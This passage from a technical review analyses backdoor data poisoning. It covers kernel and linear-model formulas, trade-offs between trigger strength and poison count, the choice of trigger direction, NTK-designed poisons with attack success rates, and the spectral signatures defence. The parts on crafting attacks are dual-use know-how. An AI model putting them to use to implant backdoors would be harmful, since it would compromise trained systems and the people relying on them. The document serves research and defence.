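Attackers usually add several poisons, and the trigger makes them resemble each other. Granziol studies the extreme case of a tight cluster, in which m poisons are effectively copies of a single point ζ with the same label y. Here k is the similarity of ζ to itself, and k₀ is its similarity to a triggered test input. Granziol assumes that the clean data have a negligible effect on how the poisons change the prediction at the triggered input.

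The calculation is then short. All m copies have the same weight β, because nothing distinguishes them. The model's prediction at ζ is mkβ, and the training equation for any one copy reads mkβ + cβ = y. So β = y/(c + km), the total weight of the cluster is m times that, and the prediction at the triggered input shifts by

k₀ · y · m / (c + km).

With c = 10 and k = k₀ = y = 1, ten poisons shift the prediction by 10/20 = 0.5, forty by 40/50 = 0.8, and ninety by 90/100 = 0.9. The first poison adds 0.091, the tenth adds 0.026 and the ninetieth adds 0.001.

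When m is much smaller than c/k, the penalty dominates the denominator and the shift is roughly k₀ym/c, so each poison adds about the same amount. The penalty still keeps the model from fitting the poisons' label, but each extra copy increases the loss from not fitting it. When m is much larger than c/k, the model already predicts the label at ζ almost perfectly, so another copy adds almost nothing and the shift levels off at k₀y/k. The shift reaches half that limit at m = c/k.

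This ceiling depends on k₀, which doesn't change as the attacker adds poisons. If the triggered test input is only half as similar to the poisons as they are to each other, the shift can't exceed half the label. Adding copies brings the shift closer to the ceiling, but it doesn't help if the poisons don't resemble the triggered inputs.

Since c = nλ, dividing the numerator and denominator by n gives k₀yθ / (λ + kθ), where θ = m/n is the poison fraction of the whole training set. If λ stays fixed as the dataset grows, the shift depends on the poison fraction, so adding clean data protects the model. If c stays fixed instead, so λ shrinks as the dataset grows, the shift depends on the number of poisons, and clean data unrelated to the trigger offer no protection.

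The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the clean data are negligible. The strong poisons in the previous subsection lie close to clean data, which is where this assumption fails. The one-point derivation, repeated for m copies, gives a formula that doesn't need it:

shift at a = (y_p − f(p)) · u(a, p) · m / (c + u(p, p) · m).

Replacing u with k and setting the clean model's prediction at the poison to zero gives Granziol's version. In the general formula, the poison's effect also grows linearly at first and then levels off, but clean data change both the speed and the ceiling. If nearby clean points explain 90% of the poison, u(p, p) is 0.1 instead of 1, and with c = 10 the effect reaches half its ceiling at 100 copies instead of 10. The ceiling is the surprise times u(a, p)/u(p, p), which can be well above the label, as in the toy example. A poison near clean data of the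 other class therefore has a larger effect once there are enough copies, but it needs more copies to get there when the penalty is large.

The other assumption, that poisons are near-copies of each other, is false for pixels, since the attacker puts the trigger on different photographs. It is more plausible for a trained network's representations. In Granziol's CIFAR-10 experiments, triggered images from different classes ended up close together in these representations, although he doesn't measure how much the remaining spread affects the theory. He also uses the cluster model to calculate the curvature that the poisons cause in the loss, which matters for detecting them.

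Granziol checked this kind of algebra against actual training in the linear case. His formula treats the trigger as a new feature added to an existing regression, rather than as a new training point. The trigger's weight is its overlap with the errors of a model that lacks it, divided by the part of the trigger that the other features don't explain. As in the formula for a new training point, the numerator measures an error to correct and the denominator counts only what is new.

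He tested it on MNIST with a four-pixel square in the corner as the trigger. The weights from the formula were nearly identical to those of a model trained from scratch on the poisoned data, and the difference looked like faint noise. The linear model classified 85% of the digits correctly, compared with the 90% he cites for logistic regression, so switching from classification to regression reduced accuracy only a little, at least on this easy task.

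### How far the kernel predicts a real network

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) only approximates the training of a real network. *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* used the NTK for indiscriminate clean-label poisoning and reports poisons that work against networks the attacker has no specific knowledge of. Hayase and Oh later used the NTK for backdoors in their test on trucks and deer.

The attacker in that test wanted the network to classify CIFAR-10 trucks with faint vertical stripes as deer. The network was a WideResNet with about ten million weights, trained on 8,000 clean images plus the poisons, so ten poisons are about 0.12% of the training set. The researchers used the kernel to design the poisons and compared them with ordinary dirty-label poisons made from random trucks.

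| Number of poisons | Designed poisons, ASR on the kernel | Designed poisons, ASR on the network | Random poisons, ASR on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2% | 11.0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 35.2% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 72.1% | 21.3% |
| 30 | 96.4% | 90.7% | 49.6% |

The kernel greatly overestimated the effect of one poison. It predicted that the attack would almost always succeed, but the poison added only 5.5 percentage points to the 5.5% of striped trucks that an unpoisoned network already classified as deer. With 30 poisons, the kernel's prediction and the network's result differed by about six points. One likely reason for the kernel's error is that the search selected poisons that did well on the kernel, so it would favour poisons that work only because of the kernel's inaccuracies as well as those that also work on the network.

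The kernel was a much better guide to which poisons are strong. It took 300 random poisons to reach an attack success rate (ASR) of 89.3%, about what 30 poisons designed using the kernel achieved. If the kernel were unrelated to how the network learns, the designed poisons would do no better than random ones.

The transfer was weaker with the checkered patch as the trigger. Ten designed poisons gave 79.8% on the kernel and 36.0% on the network, compared with 9.8% for random poisons. Clean accuracy stayed above 92.6%.

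The network's starting weights also made a large difference. In another test, Hayase and Oh attacked ConvNeXt, a more recent image classifier, on two ImageNet classes. When they trained it from random weights, a single designed poison produced an ASR of 100%, and a single random one produced 46%. When they started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a single designed poison produced 0%, and ten produced 96%. These percentages come from only 50 test images, but the gap between 100% and 0% is far too large to be noise. A kernel formula that contains only the data and the penalty can account for the starting weights only through the choice of kernel.

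The attacker in these tests knew the whole training set. Hayase and Oh also tested an attacker who knew only a quarter of it, and ten poisons still reached 73.4%, compared with 96.3% for full knowledge in the same test. The main experiment also used ten poisons and full knowledge but reached only 72.1%, so the modest decline from 96.3% to 73.4% is more reliable than the absolute numbers.

The approximation breaks down for some choices of NTK. For their main results, Hayase and Oh computed the kernel from the network's weights after training on clean data. When they computed it from the random weights at the start of training, ten poisons reached only 11.3% on the network. With the NTK of an infinitely wide network, they reached 23.1%, hardly better than the 21.3% for random poisons. Both sets of poisons worked well on the kernels they were designed for, but not on the network.

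In a lazy network the kernel would barely change during training, so the initial kernel would work as well as the final one. The difference between 11.3% and 72.1% is strong evidence that this network wasn't lazy. Its features changed enough during training to alter which poisons are effective, and the kernel became useful only once it included those changes. Theorems about infinitely wide networks therefore describe a mechanism that also operates in real networks, but they don't give reliable numbers for them. Even the kernel from the trained weights comes from a network that never saw the poisons, so it can't represent features that the network learns because of them.

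The tests are also small, and all of them use two classes. The computation needed for the kernel's predictions grows with the cube of the number of training points, and Hayase and Oh call this lack of scalability the main limitation of their approach.

### Why a different kernel resists

Not all kernels are this vulnerable. Hayase and Oh ran the same search on the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), which falls towards zero with distance much as the exponential kernel does. Ten poisons gave an ASR of only 11% with the Laplace kernel, while one poison gave 100% with the NTK. Both figures are for the images used in the search, not new test images, so they should not be compared with the 95.2% in the table. Clean accuracy was 93% for both kernels, so the Laplace kernel was more resistant without performing worse on this task.

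Hayase and Oh attribute the difference to how the two kernels treat distant points. Under the Laplace kernel, a training point affects only nearby predictions, and as σ shrinks, the model approaches a rule that copies the label of the nearest training point. One poison can then control only the inputs that are closer to it than to any clean point. Under the NTK, similarity grows as inputs move away from the origin, so a poison can affect distant inputs.

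An artificial dataset in three dimensions shows how much further a poison's effect can reach under the NTK than under the Laplace kernel. The clean data form two parallel rows, one for each class, two units apart and 200 units long. The trigger moves a point by one unit in the third dimension, which the clean data never use. A single poison lies near the middle of one row. Under the Laplace kernel, the trigger changes the prediction for just one point in that row, and the poison's effect is negligible more than ten units away. Under the NTK, the trigger changes the prediction for every point in the row. The two kernels give similar predictions for clean points.

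The clean data do not constrain predictions along the third dimension under either kernel, so the poison can determine them. The kernels differ in u(a, p), the overlap between the poison and a triggered input at the far end of the row. This overlap stays large under the NTK and vanishes under the Laplace kernel.

The comparison is harder to interpret for images than for the artificial data. The Laplace kernel compares raw pixels, but if the NTK in that test came from a trained network, as in the main experiments, it also reflects features that the network learned for telling trucks from deer. Those features may have helped the poison as much as the kernel's behaviour at long distances did. Other researchers have proved that the NTK of a simple fully connected network is equivalent to a Laplace kernel for inputs of length one, which suggests that the kernel's shape matters less when all inputs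 have the same length. The failed search for poisons that work on the Laplace kernel is also weaker evidence than a proof, because a better search might find some.

A kernel that falls with distance does not guarantee safety either. Granziol's cluster formula applies to the exponential kernel, where a cluster of poisons can shift a prediction by nearly the full label when k₀, the similarity between the poisons and the triggered input, is close to k. Two different trucks with the same faint stripes are still far apart in pixels, so a kernel that compares pixels and falls off quickly makes k₀ small. If the same kernel compares learned representations instead, training can bring the triggered images together and raise k₀.

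## How many poisoned samples and how strong a trigger an attack needs

An attacker can raise the attack success rate (ASR) by poisoning more samples or using a stronger trigger. Poisoning more samples requires access to more of the data supply, and people notice strong triggers more easily. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 calculate this trade-off in models simple enough to solve exactly.

### The trade-off in a linear model

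Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, analysed ridge regression, which is linear prediction with a penalty on large weights. Every coordinate of their training inputs is an independent standard normal number, and half of the inputs are labelled +1 and half −1, regardless of their content. The attacker takes −1 inputs making up a share θ of the whole training set, adds a trigger a·v to each and relabels them +1. Here v is a unit vector and a is the trigger's strength.

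Granziol and Flynn let the number of inputs n and their dimension d grow together at a fixed ratio d/n. The model's output on a new triggered input then approaches a normal distribution. When the penalty is negligible, which requires d to be smaller than n, the mean of that distribution is proportional to

a²θ / (1 + a²θ).

The trigger strength a appears squared because the poisons give the trigger direction a weight proportional to aθ, and a triggered test input multiplies that weight by a again. With a hundredth of the poisons, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong to get the same effect. The denominator makes the effect level off, as it does for a cluster of poisons in kernel regression.

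An unpoisoned model puts a triggered input in the attacker's class half the time, since the data contain nothing to learn. Granziol and Flynn find that the success rate rises from there in proportion to θ while θ is small, then flattens. They saw the same shape with ResNet-18 on ImageNet and with linear regression on MNIST, but the numbers did not match.

A larger penalty reduces the weight on the trigger, but it tended to make the attack more successful when the ratio d/n was like MNIST's (about 0.013) and θ was near 1%. CIFAR-10 experiments showed the same pattern. This is probably because success depends on how large the trigger's effect is relative to the random noise in the other weights, and a larger penalty can shrink the noise more than it shrinks the trigger's effect.

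### A neuron that learns to detect the trigger

A linear model can't learn new features, so Seddik and Seddik added a single trainable feature and asked how much it changes the trade-off. Their clean data come from two Gaussian clouds of equal size, with means +μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The attacker takes a share p of the source class, +μ, adds the trigger a·v to each sample and changes its label to −1. The trigger has the same strength at test time as in training.

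The model is a quadratic neuron,

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c,

and the sign of f(x) gives the class. The vector u picks out a direction in the input, and β controls how strongly the output curves along it. Training minimises the squared error on unlimited data with no penalty. Seddik and Seddik compare two cases. With β fixed at 0, the model is a linear classifier, which stands for lazy training. With u aligned to the trigger and β trained, the model stands for feature learning.

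S is half the distance between the two class means, in units of the noise within a class. The clean classifier's accuracy is Φ(S), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, so S = 1.5 gives 93%. T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) converts the trigger's strength into the same units, so a trigger of strength a moves an input by A = aT. The scaling laws also assume that v is unrelated to the difference between the classes, because otherwise the clean model would already respond to the trigger.

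Without poison, the quadratic term doesn't help, and training sets β to zero. Poisoned samples lie about A away from the clean data along the trigger direction, so the squared feature is about A² for them and much smaller for clean samples. Training then makes β negative, and the neuron moves any input with a large positive or negative u·x towards the target class.

A quadratic feature is much more sensitive to a trigger than a linear one when the trigger's size A is large. Least squares gives a feature a weight roughly proportional to the share p of poisoned samples times the feature's size on them, and a triggered test input multiplies that weight by the feature's size again. The effect is therefore roughly proportional to pA² for the linear feature, which has size A, and to pA⁴ for the quadratic feature, which has size A². With p = 0.01 and A = 6, these products are 0.36 and about 13.

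The resulting attack success rates, in the limit where poisons are rare and triggers strong, are

ASR (linear) = Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · pA²/(pA² + 2))

ASR (feature learning) = Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · pA⁴/(pA⁴ + 4)).

For S = 1.5, both start at 7%, the clean model's error rate, and approach a ceiling of 98.5%. Learning the feature does not raise the ceiling, because the clean data fix the weight along the difference between the classes, and noise in that direction keeps a few triggered inputs on the correct side. It does let the attack approach the ceiling with far fewer poisoned samples or a much weaker trigger. As the poison fraction p falls, the necessary strength A grows as p^(−1/2) if pA² must stay constant, but only as p^(−1/4) if pA⁴ must stay constant.

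To find the trigger strength A for a target ASR, let Φ(z) equal the target and let κ = S(S + z)/(1 + 2S²). The linear classifier needs A² = 2κ/((1 − κ)p), and the feature learner needs A⁴ = 4κ/((1 − κ)p). For S = 1.5 and a target of 90%, z is 1.28 and κ is 0.76.

| Poison fraction of the source class | Poison fraction of the whole set | Strength needed, linear (units of 1/T) | Strength needed, feature learning (units of 1/T) |
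|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 25 | 6 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 251 | 19 |

Solving the model's exact equations at p = 0.01 gives about 8 rather than 6, because the quadratic feature also amplifies noise along the trigger direction, and this amplification fades only as the trigger gets stronger. The other three figures barely change. The feature learner's advantage is therefore about threefold at p = 0.01 and thirteenfold at p = 0.0001.

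In both regimes, the attack barely changes accuracy on clean data. Overall accuracy changes only by a term proportional to p². The source class loses a little accuracy and the target class gains the same amount (about 0.3 percentage points for p = 0.01 and S = 1.5), so checking each class separately would reveal almost nothing.

Seddik and Seddik offer their result as a mechanism for the finding that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents can backdoor language models of very different sizes, but it explains only part of that finding. If a dataset grows a hundredfold and the number of poisons stays the same, the feature learner needs a trigger 3.2 times as strong, and the linear classifier needs one ten times as strong. If the trigger's strength is fixed instead, both laws require a fixed poison fraction, so the number of poisons must grow in proportion to the dataset.

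### Does training find the trigger direction?

The theorem for the feature learner assumes that u already points along the trigger (after rescaling by the covariance). Seddik and Seddik tested this assumption by training u together with the other parameters, for S = 1.5 and p = 0.1. The overlap between the learned direction and the trigger was 95% of its maximum at A = 4 and 64% at A = 16. Although training reduces only the loss, the ASR was within 3 percentage points of the best that any direction could give.

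The fourth-root law starts to apply at partial overlap, once the overlap exceeds roughly p^(1/4) of its maximum, which is about a third at p = 0.01 and a tenth at p = 0.0001. A single neuron with a frozen random direction is far below this threshold. Its typical overlap is 1/√d of the maximum, or about 1/55 for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072).

This is why they treat a lazy network as a linear classifier, which is the weakest step in the comparison. A lazy network contains many frozen neurons, and enough random quadratic neurons can together form the same detector as one trained neuron. The square-root law is therefore established for linear classifiers but not for every kernel method. Still, when Seddik and Seddik trained a full network in both regimes, the lazy version needed a stronger trigger at every poison fraction they tried.

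### Tests with image data

For their main tests, Seddik and Seddik used pairs of similar classes from three image collections. They estimated the mean and covariance of each pair. For the trigger, they used the direction in which images of the same class vary most. They then drew 10,000 training points from Gaussian distributions with those means and covariances and fitted both models. The results below are for 1% of the source class poisoned.

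| Data | Model | Clean accuracy | ASR, strength 1 | ASR, strength 3 | ASR, strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 and 8 | Linear | 85% | 15% | 28% | 59% |
| MNIST, 3 and 8 | Quadratic neuron | 97% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pullover and coat | Linear | 94% | 7% | 10% | 25% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pullover and coat | Quadratic neuron | 97% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ship and bird | Linear | 66% | 33% | 28% | 42% |
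| CIFAR-10, ship and bird | Quadratic neuron | 71–72% | 53% | 97% | 99% |

The linear model's 33% on CIFAR-10 is about its ordinary error rate, so the weakest trigger had no effect there. Seddik and Seddik also searched for the trigger strength needed to reach 60% and 90% ASR at poison fractions from 0.01 to 0.36 of the source class. The required strength fell as the poison fraction rose, with exponents of about −1/2 for the linear model and −1/4 for the quadratic neuron, as the theory predicts.

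This is weaker evidence than it appears. The training points came from Gaussian clouds fitted to the images, so the tests could not show what happens when the data aren't Gaussian. They also stopped at p = 0.01, so the thirteenfold advantage at p = 0.0001 comes only from the formula. In theory the two models classify clean data equally well when poison is rare, but on MNIST the quadratic neuron reached 97% and the linear model 85%. Some other difference between the models must explain this, and it may also account for part of the gap in ASR.

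### When the attacker cannot strengthen the trigger at test time

These models use the same trigger in training and at test time, which is not always realistic. An attacker can edit the training images freely, but a sticker on a real stop sign can only be so big. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) therefore held the test trigger fixed and varied only the strength of the training trigger. They found that too strong a training trigger weakens the attack.

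Their data are again two Gaussian clouds with a shared covariance. The attacker poisons a fraction θ < 1/2 of the whole training set by adding the trigger a·v to inputs from one class and giving them the other label. The classifier is linear, with a penalty on large weights and a convex loss, such as the squared or logistic loss. As in Granziol and Flynn's work, the dimension and the number of samples grow together. The theorems assume that the trigger direction is almost perpendicular to the difference between the classes, even after multiplication by powers of the covariance matrix. Random directions in high dimension usually satisfy this.

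If the test trigger has strength t, then

ASR = Φ((t·h − m)/σ),

where h is the weight that the classifier puts on the trigger direction, m measures how well its weights line up with the real difference between the classes, and σ is the standard deviation of its output. For the squared loss, Flynn and colleagues prove that

h = Pa / (Q + Ra²),

with positive constants P, Q and R that depend on the data, the penalty and the poison fraction. The weight rises with a at first, peaks at a = √(Q/R) and then falls roughly as 1/a.

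The fall happens because a classifier doesn't need a large weight to fit a poison with a strong trigger. If the poisons lie ten times as far out, a tenth of the weight gives them the same score. That small weight has little effect on the score of a test input whose trigger is still faint. With a logistic loss, h falls at least as fast as (log a)/a. In one of the simulated settings, with 300 dimensions, 5,000 samples, 20% of the training set poisoned and little variance along the trigger, the formula gives a peak weight of 0.32 at a strength of 2 and 0.15 at a strength of 8.

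Seddik and Seddik find that a stronger trigger always helps, and their result is consistent with this one. If the test trigger is as strong as the training trigger, then t = a, and the trigger's effect on the score is

a·h = Pa² / (Q + Ra²),

which rises with a and levels off without ever falling. With unlimited data, rare poison and no penalty, this expression becomes the same fraction pA²/(pA² + 2) that appears in their linear case. The two papers ask different questions about the same kind of model. An attacker who can use a strong trigger at test time benefits from one in training too, but an attacker limited to a faint test trigger should not make the training trigger much stronger. This also fits the computer search by Hayase and Oh, which weakened the stripes in the training images and left the test images alone.

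Adding more poisons can backfire in the same way. Increasing θ raises h when the training trigger is weak, but lowers it when the trigger is strong enough. The ASR does not necessarily fall, however, because m also falls.

### Why stronger training triggers improve clean accuracy

Flynn and colleagues also found that clean accuracy increases with the strength of the training trigger. A poison with a very faint trigger is practically an ordinary image with the wrong label, and fitting it pulls the classifier away from the real difference between the classes. When the trigger is strong, the classifier can fit the poison with a small weight on the trigger direction, so the pull weakens and the alignment m rises towards its value in a model trained without the poisons. They prove that m rises steadily for the squared loss. For more general losses, they prove that with unlimited data the solution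 approaches the unpoisoned one as the trigger strength a grows.

A larger m improves accuracy only when data are limited. A classifier trained on a finite sample has random errors in its weights, which add a fixed amount of noise to its output, and a larger m increases the signal relative to that noise. With unlimited data this noise disappears, and when the trigger's own contribution is negligible, increasing m scales the signal and the spread of the output equally. This is why Seddik and Seddik, who assume unlimited data, find no improvement. For logistic regression on CIFAR-10 with about three training images per dimension, Flynn and colleagues calculated that this noise made up about 20% of the variance in the output, while the trigger direction contributed less than 1%.

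They tested these predictions on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars, with 5% of the training images poisoned. The trigger was a two-by-two-pixel patch in the corner. They varied its training strength from 0 to 1.5 and kept the test strength at 0.5, which changes each colour value in the patch by about 14% of its full range. In logistic regression, clean accuracy rose steadily, the ASR peaked and fell, and Gaussian data with matching means and covariance gave nearly the same curves. ResNet-18, which the theory doesn't cover, showed the same pattern over 25 runs. Because the images were real, these results are better evidence for the shape of the curves than the tests of the quadratic neuron are for the neuron's exponents, but they cover only one pair of classes and one poison fraction.

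### Which direction the trigger should take

Two triggers of the same strength can have very different effects, depending on their direction. Both theories imply that the weakest trigger suffices in the directions where clean data vary least. In the formulas of Seddik and Seddik, the necessary strength is proportional to 1/T. If v is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix and the clean data have standard deviation s along it, then T = 1/s, so the necessary strength is proportional to s. Their commentary has this reversed, with weaker triggers sufficing in directions of large variance, which contradicts their definition of T. Their image tests used the direction of largest variance, which by the formula needs the strongest trigger.

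For the squared loss, Flynn and colleagues prove that the best trigger direction is the eigenvector of the covariance matrix with the smallest eigenvalue. In the simulated setting above, raising the variance along the trigger from 0.2 to 1.8 cuts the peak weight from 0.32 to 0.18 and moves the peak from a strength of 2.0 to 3.5. They also trained ResNet-18 with 20 eigenvectors as triggers, all at strength 0.5 in training and at test time, and low-variance directions again worked best. According to Peinemann and colleagues, an earlier proof by Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion for Gaussian data.

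A trigger can be smaller along a direction in which clean inputs barely vary, because a classifier can put a large weight on that direction while adding almost no noise to its predictions. For a given poison fraction, the attacker still needs the same A, the distance in units of noise. A person may be less likely to see the smaller change, but the poisoned input lies just as far outside the normal range of the clean data.

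### When one poison is enough

The extreme case of low variance is a direction that the clean data never use, but the one-poison theorem that Peinemann and colleagues prove for linear classifiers does not require one. It assumes that every training input has length at most R, and that the classifier minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y w·x),

where a larger C means a weaker penalty. It also assumes that the classifier's output always stays between −B and B on clean inputs. The attacker knows R, C, B, the number of training points n and the training method. The poison is a random direction scaled to length r, with the label +1.

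Let τ be a bound, usually small in high dimension, on the cosine of the angle between the poison and every clean input. Suppose training ends with the poison's score below 1, so that its loss is still positive. At the minimum, the weight vector equals C times the sum of the inputs that still have a loss, each multiplied by its label. Taking the inner product with the poison gives its score. The poison itself contributes Cr², and each clean input can subtract at most CτRr, so the score is at least C(r² − nτRr). If r is large enough, this exceeds 1, which contradicts the assumption. The poison's score must therefore reach 1 when

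r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

At test time the attacker adds B copies of the poison to an input. This raises the score by at least B, enough to overturn any clean prediction.

The condition is hard to meet with ordinary data. For 10,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each, and with R and C set to 1, τ = 0.09 holds with a probability above 99%, and the poison then has to be about 900 times as long as the longest clean image. If the attacker knows a direction in which the clean data have no component, τ is zero and r only has to exceed 1/√C, which is 1 here. An image set in which some pixels never change has such directions.

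The poison's length in the theorem grows in proportion to n, whereas extending the square-root law to a single poison would make it grow only as √n. The theorem has to cover the worst case, in which every clean input pulls against the poison. In Gaussian data most of these pulls cancel, which helps explain why much shorter poisons worked on real datasets.

The theorem for linear regression is similar, but the attacker also needs to query the trained model. This is because the attacker wants an exact output value, and the trigger strength needed to produce it depends on the model's prediction for each input. Experiments without query access gave comparable errors.

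The extension to ReLU networks of any depth, in which each layer sets negative values to zero, needs many more assumptions. The layers must be wide, have no constant terms and start from random Gaussian weights, and training must follow the gradient of the squared error in infinitely small steps. The theorem also assumes limits on how far the weights move and how large the network's errors get during training. The attacker needs to know the architecture and how quickly the output can change near the poison. Under these conditions, a long enough poison eventually receives a positive score.

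The trigger then works because these networks have no constant terms, so multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. A test image plus a large multiple of the poison is almost a scaled-up poison, so its score is positive too. The bounds are informative only if the weights move little, which is close to the lazy regime. The theorem therefore doesn't show that one poison suffices for a network that learns its features, although the quadratic neuron suggests that such a network may need a weaker trigger.

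## The spectral signatures defence: its theorem and its first tests

If a network learns a feature that detects the trigger, that feature responds strongly to poisoned samples and hardly at all to clean ones, so the two groups should have different learned representations. Tran and colleagues built their defence on this idea. The defender needs no clean data and doesn't have to know the trigger or the target class, but must guess the number of poisons. Granziol and Flynn instead use "spectral signatures" to mean patterns in the input Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input).

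### The algorithm

The defender starts with a suspect training set and an upper bound b on the number of poisons in a class.

1. Train the network on the whole suspect set, including any poisons.
2. Take one class and run all its images through the trained network. Record the learned representation R(x) of each image x.
3. Compute the mean representation of the class and subtract it from each R(x). The results form the rows of a matrix M, with one row per image.
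4. Find the top right singular vector v of M. This is the top eigenvector of the class's covariance matrix, scaled to length one.
5. Give each image an outlier score, the square of its row's projection onto v.
6. Discard the 1.5b images with the highest scores.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every class, then train a new network from random weights on the remaining images.

The defender trains the first network on the poisons because its representations reveal the trigger only if the network has learned it. That network then contains the backdoor, so the defender discards it. The defender searches each class separately because the poisons all carry the target label and are a minority within that class. In the dataset as a whole, the differences between classes would hide them. The scores are squared projections because the sign of v is arbitrary, so the poisons may lie at either end. The extra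 half in 1.5b leaves room for clean images that score higher than some poisons.

### When the top eigenvector separates the groups

Lemma 3.1 of Tran and colleagues gives a condition under which this works. Let ε be the share of the class that is poisoned, and assume it is less than half. Let σ² be a limit on the variance of both the clean and the poisoned representations in every direction. The lemma requires the distance L between the mean of the clean representations and the mean of the poisoned ones to satisfy

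L ≥ σ√(6/ε).

Then, for some threshold t, less than a fraction ε of the clean samples lie further than t from the class mean along v, and less than a fraction ε of the poisons lie closer than t.

The proof first shows that v leans towards the line between the two means. If Δ is the vector from one mean to the other, the covariance matrix of the mixed class is

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

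The first two terms add at most σ² to the variance in any direction. The last term adds ε(1 − ε)L² along the line between the means and nothing at right angles to it. Since v is the direction of largest variance, the variance along v is at least ε(1 − ε)L². It is also at most σ² + ε(1 − ε)(v·Δ)². Putting the two together gives

(v·Δ)² ≥ L² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε)).

If L² is at least 6σ²/ε and ε is below 1/2, the right-hand side is at least 4σ²/ε, so the two means are at least 2σ/√ε apart along v.

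The rest follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with finite variance. At most a fraction ε of a group can lie more than σ/√ε from its mean. If the two groups' means are 2σ/√ε apart, a threshold halfway between them leaves at most a fraction ε of each group on the wrong side.

The published proof has a small gap. The scores measure distance from the mean of the whole class, and the poisons shift that mean towards themselves. This multiplies the usable distance between the groups by 1 − 2ε, a factor the proof omits. The omission is harmless when poisons make up less than about 5% of the class. With 500 poisons among 5,000 clean images, the argument needs a separation of about 9σ instead of 8σ. Tran and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants, and a slightly larger constant repairs the step.

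For a CIFAR-10 class with 5,000 clean images, the lemma's condition works out as follows.

| Poisons added | Share of the class | Separation required |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.1% | 8.1σ |
| 50 | 1.0% | 24.6σ |
| 5 | 0.1% | 77.5σ |

With a hundredth of the poisons, the separation has to be about ten times as large, because poisons add variance roughly equal to their share times the squared separation. In the models that Seddik and Seddik solved, the attack's success depends on a similar product, the poison fraction times the squared size of the feature that detects the trigger. An attacker with fewer poisons therefore needs a larger feature, which would keep the spectral signature about as strong. This would favour the defender if attack and detection had the same threshold, but the lemma does not imply that they do.

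The lemma's guarantee is also weaker than it looks. With 500 poisons, up to 454 clean images may lie beyond the threshold along with at least 455 poisons, and the lemma doesn't determine which of these score highest. In the worst case, the 750 images that the defender discards include 454 clean images and only 296 poisons. To be sure of removing at least 455 poisons, a defender who relied on the lemma alone would have to discard almost twice as many images as there are poisons.

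The lemma describes whole distributions, and Tran and colleagues extend it to finite samples by raising the constant from 6 to 10 and requiring on the order of d·log(n)/ε samples, where d is the length of a representation. In a later retest on the same kind of network, the representations had 4,096 numbers. With that length and 500 poisons, the expression comes to almost 400,000, while the class has 5,500 images. The guarantee therefore probably doesn't cover CIFAR-10, although the unspecified constant in front of the expression could change this.

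The condition is not necessary either. If both groups are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, then with unlimited data v points exactly along the line between the means, however close they are. 500 poisons then satisfy the definition at a separation of 4σ, half the separation the lemma requires. Most importantly, the lemma assumes that the representations are well separated, and whether training separates them has to be measured.

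### The tests on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues used a standard residual network and dirty-label poisons. They chose eight pairs of classes, four by hand and four at random, and in each pair they made poisons from images of one class and used the other as the target. Each trigger was a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape, in most cases with a random position and colour. They tested 18 triggers in all, each with 250 and with 500 poisons.

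They recorded the three largest singular values of the centred representations in two attacks, one with planes labelled "bird" and one with cars labelled "cat".

| Images in the class | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and poisoned planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

The poisons raised the largest singular value by 35% for birds and 85% for cats, much more than they raised the other two. The mean representations, which had lengths of about 79 for birds and 89 for cats, shifted by only 6.2 and 7.3.

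These figures allow a rough check of the lemma. Poisons shift the class mean by ε times their separation from the clean images. If there were 500 poisons, ε was 1/11 and the planes lay about 68 units from the birds. The largest singular value of the clean birds gives a standard deviation of 1,194/√5,000, or 17 units. The separation was therefore about 4σ for birds, and the same calculation gives 5.6σ for cats. Both are well below the 8σ in the lemma, but in the tests on these two pairs with 500 poisons, the defence never left more than 7 of them in the data.

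The defence worked because v only has to align with the line between the means, which happens when the variance along that line is larger than in any other direction. The planes added ε(1 − ε)L² ≈ 380 to the variance along that line, more than the clean birds' variance of 285 in their most variable direction.

The first network, trained with the poisons, had an attack success rate (ASR) between 74% and 99.8% with 250 poisons, and above 90% for 12 of the 18 triggers. With 500 poisons, the ASR was between 90% and 99.9%. One round of removal eliminated every poison in 20 of the 36 runs. It left between 1 and 14 poisons in 14 of the others, and 24 and 57 in the remaining two, both out of 250. After retraining, the ASR was never more than 1.5 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data. Clean accuracy was between 92.2% and 93.0%, compared with 92.7% for the clean network. Results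 were similar for VGG, an older network design, with 500 poisons, where the defence removed every poison in 13 of 18 runs and left at most 23 in the rest.

The two runs that left the most poisons also had the weakest backdoors, with ASRs of 74% and 83%. This fits the idea that a network that relies less on the trigger also separates the poisons less.

Tran and colleagues also tried the method on the images themselves instead of the representations. It failed, even when they turned off data augmentation so that the trigger always stayed in the same place, because photographs differ in many ways unrelated to the trigger. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel moves an image by at most √3, or about 1.7, while making a whole CIFAR-10 image brighter by 0.1 moves it by 5.5. Training has to amplify the trigger before the covariance shows it. Simpler statistics on the representations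 didn't work either. The poisons' representations had somewhat different lengths from those of clean images, but the lengths overlapped a lot.

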